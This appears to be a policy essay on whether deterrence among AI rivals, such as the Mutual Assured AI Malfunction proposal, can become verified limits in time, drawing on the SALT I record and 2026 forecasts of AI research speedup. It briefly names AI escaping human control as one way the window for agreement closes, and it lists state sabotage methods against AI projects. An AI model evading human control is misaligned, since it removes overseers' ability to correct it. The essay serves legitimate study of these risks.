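# Whether AI timelines leave time for deterrence to mature into verified restraint

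## The question and the terms it uses

The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with nuclear weapons long before they agreed to limit them. Each had been able to devastate the other for roughly fifteen years when they signed SALT I, the 1972 agreements that first capped their long-range missiles and missile defences. Some strategists expect the leading states in artificial intelligence (AI) to follow a similar course, first deterring one another from using AI to gain dominance and later agreeing on limits that each can check. Whether they reach such an agreement depends partly on how much time they have. Many researchers think AI could go from human level to something far more powerful in a few years or even months, which is much less time than the nuclear rivals had.

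### Deterrence without agreed limits

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that the act isn't worth it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that a state can do this by convincing an attacker either that the attack will probably fail or that its consequences will be unacceptable even if it succeeds. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of unacceptable consequences. Its foundation is a second-strike capability, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as the ability to launch a devastating nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack meant to disarm.

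When both sides have that ability, they are mutually vulnerable. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, defined the term after noticing that people on both sides of the debate over it had not. Two countries are mutually vulnerable if neither can physically stop the other from inflicting destruction that outweighs whatever they are fighting over. This condition concerns weapons and defences, and it does not guarantee deterrence, which is an effect on behaviour. Perkovich points out that a government that cares far more than its rival about a disputed territory may run risks that the rival will not. Mutual vulnerability also does not depend on anyone's consent. Brad Roberts, a former US defence official whom Perkovich quotes, expects the United States and China to be mutually vulnerable whether or not the United States accepts this politically.

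Arms control depends on consent. It limits the development, production, testing, deployment or use of weapons, and Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, adds that the limits can apply to either the number of weapons or their characteristics. Some limits are agreed without any way to verify compliance. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement was non-binding and gave neither country a way to inspect the other's command system.

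Verified restraint demands more than deterrence. It requires agreed limits on a capability and ways for each side to check that the other keeps them. Some checks work from a distance. A state can watch a rival's missile fields without anyone's permission by using its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Other checks need access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

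The United States and China show that states can have deterrence and mutual vulnerability without arms control or verified restraint. China has worked for decades to secure a second-strike capability against the United States. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put its arsenal at about 620 warheads in January 2026, a small fraction of the American stockpile but enough to make a nuclear war with China ruinous. Yet the two countries have never agreed to limit their nuclear forces. They last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained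 no steps towards limits.

Part of the reason is that verification can make a state more vulnerable. Chinese officials have told the Americans that details about a small arsenal would make it easier to destroy in a first strike, so the transparency an agreement requires could weaken the deterrent it is supposed to stabilise. Perkovich observed in 2022 that the United States and Russia were the only nuclear-armed states that had ever negotiated nuclear arms control agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor have begun. Deterrence between the two countries continues without the treaty, but its expiry ended the declarations from which outsiders had learned how many weapons each side deployed.

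### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence between AI rivals is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 and named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They start from the premise that any major power would act if a rival approached superintelligence alone, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

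A rival that succeeded would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. If it kept control, it might use the AI to locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to design an effective missile defence, and so take away other states' ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will threaten to sabotage such a project before it gets that far. The measures they describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a system during training so that it turns out badly, then to open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power plants, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

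Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat to deter bids for unilateral dominance, not AI in general. They want states to leave alone datacentres that merely run consumer services. They single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy and each generation designs the next.

Deterrence requires the rivals to be mutually vulnerable in a new sense, with their AI projects directly at risk and their populations only indirectly. Large datacentres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying them would make construction take three to five times as long. Even a buried project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The rivals also remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons.

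A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM threatens to make a rival's bid for dominance fail, which is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Critics doubt that rivals could detect a dangerous project in time, a concern raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, looks for changes that would let the scheme meet the conditions for deterrence.

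Hendrycks and colleagues write that the MAIM standoff "is not meant to persist for decades", and they expect its incentives to move states towards verification. A state that fears sabotage cannot safely build a more capable AI, even for peaceful purposes. If it lets rivals inspect the project and they find no bid for dominance, they have less reason to sabotage it. The rivals also gain, because they no longer have to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to attack. Inspection could then replace some spying, and jointly controlled off-switches could replace some sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to build verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence would give them one. They hope MAIM will hold off the most destabilising projects "for some years" while this happens. Eventually, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a slow recursion under multilateral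 supervision, with the benefits shared by negotiation.

That is a prediction about what governments would find worthwhile, and no pair of AI rivals has yet confirmed it. The nuclear record suggests some caution, because mutual vulnerability gave the United States and China an interest in limits and they still have none. But a nuclear deterrent threatens a country only if war comes, whereas MAIM would threaten a project the country is trying to finish, which might lead governments to take limits seriously sooner.

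Verified restraint is easier to describe than the path to it from deterrence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. The most promising thing to limit and check is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Specialists measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to count than ideas or software, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can track them much as they track enriched uranium.

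### Timelines, takeoff and the window

People who say that AI is coming "soon" or "fast" may be referring to its timeline or its takeoff. A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. A fast takeoff can follow a long timeline.

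Suppose that AI reaches human level in 2050, and that human researchers would need another ten years to get from there to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, however, it could go faster. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if bottlenecks reduced the overall speedup to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would take one year. In this scenario, the timeline to human-level AI is more than twenty years, but the takeoff from there to superintelligence lasts only one. A government that began to worry only when it saw human-level AI would have that one year to respond.

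The opposite combination is also possible. AI might reach human level in 2028, but shortages of chips and electricity, or experiments that can't be sped up, might then stretch the takeoff to fifteen years. Although the timeline would be very short, the same slow-to-worry government would have far more time to negotiate. The speed of a real takeoff is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, has warned that it could take days to weeks.

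Diplomacy therefore depends on a third quantity, the window, which is the time between when rivals see that they need limits and when limits can no longer be imposed or verified. The window can be much shorter than the timeline because governments may notice the problem late.

*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines a risk awareness moment as a point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become possible, "though not inevitable". The relevant people might be a few officials or a whole electorate, depending on the measure. Guest saw a reason to expect little time after such a moment. The events most likely to frighten people are an AI-caused disaster or a display of very powerful AI, and systems capable of either may already be close to causing an irreversible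 catastrophe. In a fast takeoff, the general public might not have a risk awareness moment at all.

The window can close in several ways. One is that AI escapes human control, after which an agreement between governments would no longer matter. Another is that the technology changes so that existing methods can no longer verify limits on it. Something similar happened with the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), a missile payload of several warheads, each with its own target. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. AI limits that depend on counting chips would have a similar problem if developers learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

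The window can also close because power shifts. If one rival expects to be strong enough soon to ignore an agreement, the other has little reason to trust its promise to comply, and the agreement fails even though both sides would prefer it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Guest cites the inability to make credible commitments as one reason the United States and China might fail to regulate AI training even if both fully understood the danger.

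### The pessimistic argument

With these terms in hand, the case against deterrence maturing in time is short.

1. Nuclear rivals needed a long series of steps between mutual vulnerability and verified limits.
2. AI rivals would need the same steps.
3. Those steps cannot be shortened much.
4. The window for AI is shorter than the shortened series.

Therefore deterrence between AI rivals will not mature into verified restraint in time.

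The conclusion depends on comparing two lengths of time. Let *L* be the time needed for the steps that remain when the window opens, shortened as much as is feasible, and let *W* be the length of the window. The pessimist claims that *L* is greater than *W*. Fujimoto and Benz give the intuition behind this claim by contrasting nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades, with AI, which may have changed by the time negotiators finish discussing it. But *L* and *W* are both uncertain, and a premise can sound plausible even when the comparison it supports is close.

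The premise is that the nuclear rivals *needed* a long series of steps, not just that they took a long time. It would be false if the years before SALT I were mostly delay, because the superpowers could have made a usable agreement much earlier but were unwilling to. It would be weaker if they could have taken some of the successive steps at the same time. For the premise to hold, the record has to show that some steps had to wait for others, for example that negotiators could not limit missiles until somebody had found a way to count them.

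Even if all those steps were necessary in the nuclear case, AI rivals might be able to skip some. They already have satellites, hotlines and a large body of thought about deterrence that nobody had in 1950. A modest agreement might also need less preparation than SALT I did. *The Scramble*, an essay on how a US president might suddenly come to take superintelligence seriously, argues for a quick interim deal with China that relies on spies, satellites, inspectors and export data, with better methods to follow. If such a deal could hold, the second premise would be wrong, and restraint could come sooner than the nuclear case suggests. But the premise could also be wrong because AI rivals may need steps that nuclear rivals never had to take, which could make restraint take longer. Private companies lead AI development, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI lacks anything like the physical measurements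 inspectors use to check weapons.

To argue that the steps are hard to shorten, the pessimist can point to ordinary practice. *The Scramble* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to bring into operation. Evidence that governments could work much faster under pressure would count against the third premise, as would a demonstration that much of the work can be done beforehand. For example, a draft text and tested inspection equipment would leave less to do when the window opened. A US president might also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by using an executive agreement. By the essay's estimate, fewer than a hundred people work full-time on verifying limits on frontier AI, and the number could grow a hundredfold or more once governments cared. AI might also help with negotiation and inspection. None of this would refute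 the premise unless it shortened the slowest steps, because finishing a draft a year early would not help if the inspectors were still not ready.

The fourth premise would fail if the window were longer than the pessimist thinks, which could happen if powerful AI arrived late, governments became alarmed early, or takeoff were slow. Deterrence might also lengthen the window, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect a MAIM standoff to postpone superintelligence. In that case, estimating *W* would require a forecast of AI progress that accounts for what rivals do to one another's projects. *L* may also depend on *W*. If powerful AI comes soon, while only a few companies and states can build it and the chips are still in large, visible datacentres, there may be fewer parties who need to agree and less for them to check. A short timeline would then reduce both the work and the time available for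 it, and the pessimist would have to show that the time shrinks more.

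## How the nuclear rivals spent the years before SALT

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements on 26 May 1972. The nuclear rivals are said to have taken about fifteen years to get from mutual vulnerability to agreed limits, but that figure depends on the starting date, and there is a case for at least four.

| Starting point | Date | Time to SALT I |
|---|---|---|
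| First Soviet atomic test | August 1949 | 22 years 9 months |
| Soviet two-stage hydrogen bomb, with long-range bombers entering service | November 1955 | 16 years 6 months |
| Sputnik, the first artificial satellite | October 1957 | 14 years 8 months |
| A Soviet force able to survive a first strike | about mid-1965 | about 7 years |

In 1949 the Soviet Union had a bomb but no good way to get it to America. The intercontinental bombers and missiles it later built were long only a "veneer" on a military concerned mainly with the lands around its borders, according to the CIA's history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Sputnik proved that a Soviet rocket could cross an ocean, but the missiles that followed were few and easy to destroy. A Kennedy-era estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* put 80 to 85 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missiles in "soft" sites,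 with little protection against a nearby nuclear explosion, and projected that about a third would be in hardened silos by mid-1965. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) forecast a marked improvement in the Soviet ability to retaliate by the end of the decade.

Mutual vulnerability arrived gradually, and the mid-1960s fit its definition best. An earlier date is also defensible. A president planning a first strike in 1960 could not have been sure of destroying the whole Soviet arsenal, and American caution in the Cuban missile crisis suggests that this doubt already mattered a lot. Washington acknowledged the condition in September 1967, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States had no first-strike capability and that the Soviets could do it unacceptable damage. SALT I followed less than five years later.

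### Surviving an attack, then catching up

A state whose few missiles are easy to destroy has good reason to refuse a limit on them. President Johnson met this refusal in January 1964, when he proposed a freeze on strategic nuclear vehicles (his term for planes and missiles), "whether offensive or defensive". His officials expected an agreement to take three or four years to negotiate, according to a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

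In July 1964 a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because the Russians would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964). When the Americans presented their inspection plan in August, Soviet diplomats objected that it was excessive, although it did not require them to open their inventories. The Soviet delegate hinted in private that something might be possible without the inspections. But the agency's historians thought that Moscow would also reject any measure that preserved American superiority.

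In principle, the United States could have reduced its forces to the Soviet level. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had proposed that each country keep a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles while the two disarmed, and Soviet statements suggested fewer than a hundred delivery vehicles each. Moscow offered to let inspectors see the declared missiles at their launch sites. Washington rejected the plan because it would have ended US superiority and closed US foreign bases at the outset. In 1968, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, still insisted on overall numerical superiority.

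The Soviet Union reached equality by building more missiles. The Americans stopped adding missiles in 1967, at 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 on submarines. By the time talks opened in 1969, the Soviets had about 1,000 on land. Raymond Garthoff writes in *SALT Treaties* that Moscow equivocated over the American offer of talks from December 1966 until May 1968, when numerical parity was in sight. The timing is consistent with the Soviets waiting for parity but doesn't prove it, because they also gave other reasons. American analysts could not tell where the build-up would end. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, many thought Moscow wanted supremacy, while the board that wrote the national estimates doubted that Moscow could hope for a decisive lead.

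### Counting from space

The Soviets would not admit enough inspectors, so any limit had to wait until each side could count the other's missiles from outside. The United States gained that ability on 18 August 1960 with the first fully successful mission of Corona, a satellite that dropped its exposed film back to Earth. *CORONA*, from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, records that the flight photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory and returned more film than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. In 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that both sides could now photograph each other by satellite.

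American officials took years to agree that satellite photographs were enough to verify a missile agreement. In 1964 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was more willing to rely on them than the CIA or the Defense Department, and the freeze proposal went to Geneva with a demand for on-site inspections, though nobody had settled how many. The CIA and the Joint Chiefs still had reservations in March 1967. The government as a whole did not accept that national technical means could verify a missile agreement until August 1968, eight years after Corona began returning pictures, and even then it meant to ask for further verification measures.

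### Missile defence and the meeting at Glassboro

Negotiators also needed some idea of what an agreement was for. A group of mostly American writers worked this out around 1960 and 1961, most famously Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control*. They argued that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely without disarming or becoming friends. In their view, stability depended on whether either side could gain by striking first. Weapons that could survive an attack made the balance steadier, while weapons that threatened the other side's ability to retaliate made it more dangerous.

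This reasoning implies that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, could speed up an arms race even though they only protect people. A modest defence could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit first. Fearing this, the enemy would build more missiles to be sure of getting through, and the first state would then want more missiles or a bigger defence of its own.

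By late 1966 the Soviets were deploying a defensive system around Moscow. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told reporters in London in February 1967 that such a system was "not a cause of the arms race" but a way to prevent deaths. British ministers countered that new defences lead to new offensive weapons. According to a record of the talks in the National Security Archive (1967), he replied that he fully understood the technicalities and the cost.

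Johnson and McNamara tried again when they met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* shows that the two sides misunderstood each other. Kosygin said that offensive weapons, not defences, were the cause of the trouble. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both. Kosygin seems to have thought that the Americans wanted to restrict only defences, and Johnson spent part of the afternoon correcting him. Kosygin was also shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara meant that an attacker could always overwhelm a defence at lower cost, but Kosygin took this for a commercial approach to human survival. Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly for a time and place for talks. Kosygin answered that Vietnam and the Middle East should come first.

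Gromyko seems to have understood the American argument about stability before the Glassboro summit, and to have disliked where it left his country. A few months before the meeting, he sent the Americans a statement that described the same spiral of offence and defence as they did, but blamed the side piling up offensive missiles. He accused Washington of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve its lead. His statement gives reason to doubt that Soviet incomprehension was the main obstacle, though Glassboro is often presented as the moment when the Americans taught the Soviets about stability. The National Security Archive's *Strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes McNamara lecturing a "bemused" Kosygin, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's historians concluded that Kosygin failed to understand.

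The Soviets did change their position, and in December 1970 they proposed a treaty limiting only missile defences, leaving offensive weapons for later. It is hard to know how much of this change came from new beliefs about deterrence. Podvig (2021), in *In defense of silo based ICBMs*, argues that by the end of 1969 it was well understood that defences could do little against simple decoys. Garthoff likewise thinks both sides' doubts about value for money made the treaty easier to reach. An agreement on defences alone would also have let Moscow go on modernising its missiles.

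The Americans did not consistently believe in limiting missile defences either. In September 1967 McNamara announced a "thin" ABM system, chiefly against China, which had tested a hydrogen bomb that June. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, proposed another in 1969, and according to the National Security Archive they did not at first intend the strict limits they later accepted. Each government needed a reason to limit defences, but they did not need to have the same one.

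### Agreeing to talk

By March 1967 the two governments had agreed in principle to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons. The US ambassador in Moscow then proposed starting on 12 April but got no reply. The war in Vietnam was part of the reason. The State Department's historians describe a Soviet "freeze" in relations that began after American air strikes there in 1965. But Moscow made exceptions when it saw a strong interest in doing so. It signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967 and went on negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says "monopolized the stage" at Geneva.

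Johnson wrote to Kosygin again in January and May 1968. According to the exchange of letters in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kosygin expressed interest on 21 June, Johnson suggested a joint announcement the next day, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June. Johnson announced the talks on 1 July.

President Johnson's officials had failed to settle on a position in early 1967, when the Joint Chiefs objected to giving up missile defences or improved missiles. In 1968 they agreed on one in eight weeks, starting from a staff study of that April. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the responsible committee that its job was not to find reasons why agreement was impossible. The proposal that Johnson approved in August would have frozen the number of land-based launchers and missile submarines and allowed each side the same fixed number of ABM launchers. It left out bombers and relied on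 satellites for verification if the Soviets would not agree to further checks.

Kosygin had suggested that the talks begin in Geneva on 30 September 1968. On 20 August Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the summit announcement planned for the next day never came. Johnson kept trying to arrange a summit until December, over the objections of Nixon, who had just won the election. The Soviet foreign ministry repeated its willingness to talk on the day Nixon took office, but his administration spent nine months preparing. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXII*, the administration set up a Verification Panel only in July 1969, to study whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance. The talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November, more than thirteen months late. During those months the United States successfully tested MIRVs, which made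 a limit on launchers less valuable.

### From Helsinki to Moscow

The first session lasted five weeks and dealt mostly with what each side wanted to discuss. The main negotiations began in Vienna in April 1970, and the delegations soon disagreed about what counted as a strategic weapon. The Soviets wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other country's territory. According to the State Department's account, which Russian Life reprinted as *SALT I Treaty* (2007), this definition covered American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers but not the Soviet medium-range missiles that threatened Western Europe. The Americans wanted to count only intercontinental weapons and refused to bargain away forces that protected their allies.

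The other dispute was over sequence. Moscow wanted to limit ABM systems first, while Washington insisted on linking ABM limits to limits on offensive missiles because the Soviets were adding about 200 intercontinental missiles a year. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe how Kissinger got around the deadlock. On 9 January 1971, without telling the secretary of state or the American delegation, he offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, an ABM agreement together with a freeze on new intercontinental missiles. Dobrynin reported agreement in principle within about a month. Kissinger then waited, partly because the Soviet leadership was preoccupied with a Communist Party congress.

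The two governments announced the understanding on 20 May 1971. Kissinger had hoped for signatures that autumn, but working out the details took another year. In September 1971 the two governments finished a smaller agreement on preventing the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The negotiation, from Helsinki to the Moscow summit, took thirty months.

SALT produced two main agreements, one of which was the ABM Treaty. The treaty had no end date, though either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It allowed each country two ABM sites with up to 100 launchers at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. It also banned the testing and deployment of ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Its purpose was to keep both countries vulnerable. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* explains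 that the two sites could not provide a nationwide defence or a base for one, so each side's retaliatory missiles would still get through. The preamble, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), says that limiting defences would also help curb the race in offensive arms.

The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea for five years, but allowed for those already under construction. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls it essentially a holding action while the two countries worked on something more comprehensive. Both it and the ABM Treaty relied for verification on national technical means, such as reconnaissance satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and a joint commission would handle questions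 about compliance. The United States launched its last Corona reconnaissance satellite the day before the signing.

### Necessary steps and delay

Some of these steps had to happen in order. The Soviets were unlikely to accept a freeze while most of their missiles were vulnerable to a first strike. Because inspectors were ruled out, nobody could verify a limit on launchers until there were satellites to count them. The negotiators also had to decide which weapons they were limiting before they could settle the numbers. Rough parity probably had to come first too, though for political reasons, because Moscow would not sign away its chance to catch up and Washington would not cut its forces to help.

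Other work did not have to be done in sequence. The theory of arms control appeared while the Soviet Union was still building a survivable force, and Corona reconnaissance satellites were already flying. American agencies could have settled their argument about satellite evidence in the mid-1960s instead of returning to it in 1967, 1968 and 1969. Talks on missile defence could also have run alongside the non-proliferation negotiations, since the superpowers had already agreed on the subject matter.

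The clearest delay ran from September 1968, when the talks were due to open, to November 1969, when they did. Neither side needed those months to build a survivable force or learn to count missiles. The fifteen months between the unanswered American offer of March 1967 and Kosygin's acceptance are harder to classify. They were also delay if Vietnam was the obstacle, but if Garthoff is right about parity, the Soviets were using them to catch up.

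It is similarly unclear how much the negotiation itself achieved. The 1972 agreements look much like the proposal Johnson approved in August 1968: a freeze on missile launchers, equal limits on defences, no limits on bombers and verification by satellite. But Soviet intercontinental missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the nearly four years of diplomacy, so a freeze in 1968 would have left Moscow with a much smaller force, and it might have refused the same terms then.

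These distinctions allow a rough estimate of the shortest path. If the Soviets would have negotiated seriously without parity, thirty months of talks could have begun in April 1967 and ended in October 1969, a little over four years after the mid-1965 starting date. If parity had to be in sight, talks could have begun in September 1968 and ended in April 1971, nearly six years after the starting date. The negotiation might also have gone faster. Kissinger's offer to Dobrynin led to signed agreements in sixteen and a half months, but he could draw on more than a year of formal talks that had shown where the disagreements lay.

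The first premise of the pessimistic argument therefore holds, but in a weaker form. There were real steps between mutual vulnerability and verified limits, but they account for perhaps four to six years, not fifteen. Once both governments were willing to talk and had the means to check an agreement, the rest took one and a half to two and a half years. *L* would start nearer the lower figures for AI rivals who had already met those conditions, but for other rivals it would have to include the time needed to meet them.

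This evidence comes from one pair of countries and one kind of weapon, which is too little to establish a general rule. Everything that came before SALT can look like a cause of it, and there is no second superpower rivalry in which negotiators tried without parity or without satellites. The United States and China show that satellites and mutual vulnerability are not sufficient to produce such an agreement. The estimates also assume that removing a delay would leave everything else unchanged. Without the war in Vietnam, for instance, the Soviets might have talked earlier, or they might have kept building until they felt secure.

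SALT shows that two hostile states can negotiate verified limits on their most important weapons in thirty months, even while one of them is fighting a war against the other's ally. A single case can't establish that thirty months is the minimum, so a pessimist can't treat the nuclear timetable as a limit on how fast AI rivals could move.

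## How much time AI forecasts leave, against how long agreements take

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that the time left to limit AI is shorter than the time rivals need to agree. Testing this premise requires a forecast of when AI could become too advanced for limits to work, and an estimate of how long the United States and China would take to negotiate them. The AI forecasts shortened abruptly in November 2026, mostly because of one investigation at one company.

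### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

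The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration could be an artefact, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

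METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the result, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no other change in the rate, an explanation that the unreleased models rule out.

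A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI improves through more training compute and through better software, which gets more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

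Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of research labour multiplied by experimental compute. If experimental compute stays fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so they need still more labour to keep up the faster pace. Cotra estimates that they need roughly ten times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times. If that speedup keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

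The same investigation suggests that governments may learn of such a change months after it happens. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later, which would be almost a third of a takeoff that lasted a year.

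### The forecasts that followed

In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed by more than two years about when an "automated coder" would arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

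Their favourite method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that coders at the leading companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of twenty. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The starting value was disputed. Anthropic's employees had reported a speedup of about four, while an experiment by METR had found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who relied heavily on AI were less willing to take part.

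METR's November report overturned these forecasts. The forecasters estimate from it that AI is now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

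The group used several methods to estimate when AI will become a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to work on) gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gives late 2027. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. The group's full model, once adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, but the median is later if the group also assumes that the speedup was only 1.2 in May.

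The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of it. If that data exaggerates the acceleration, those methods will all be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

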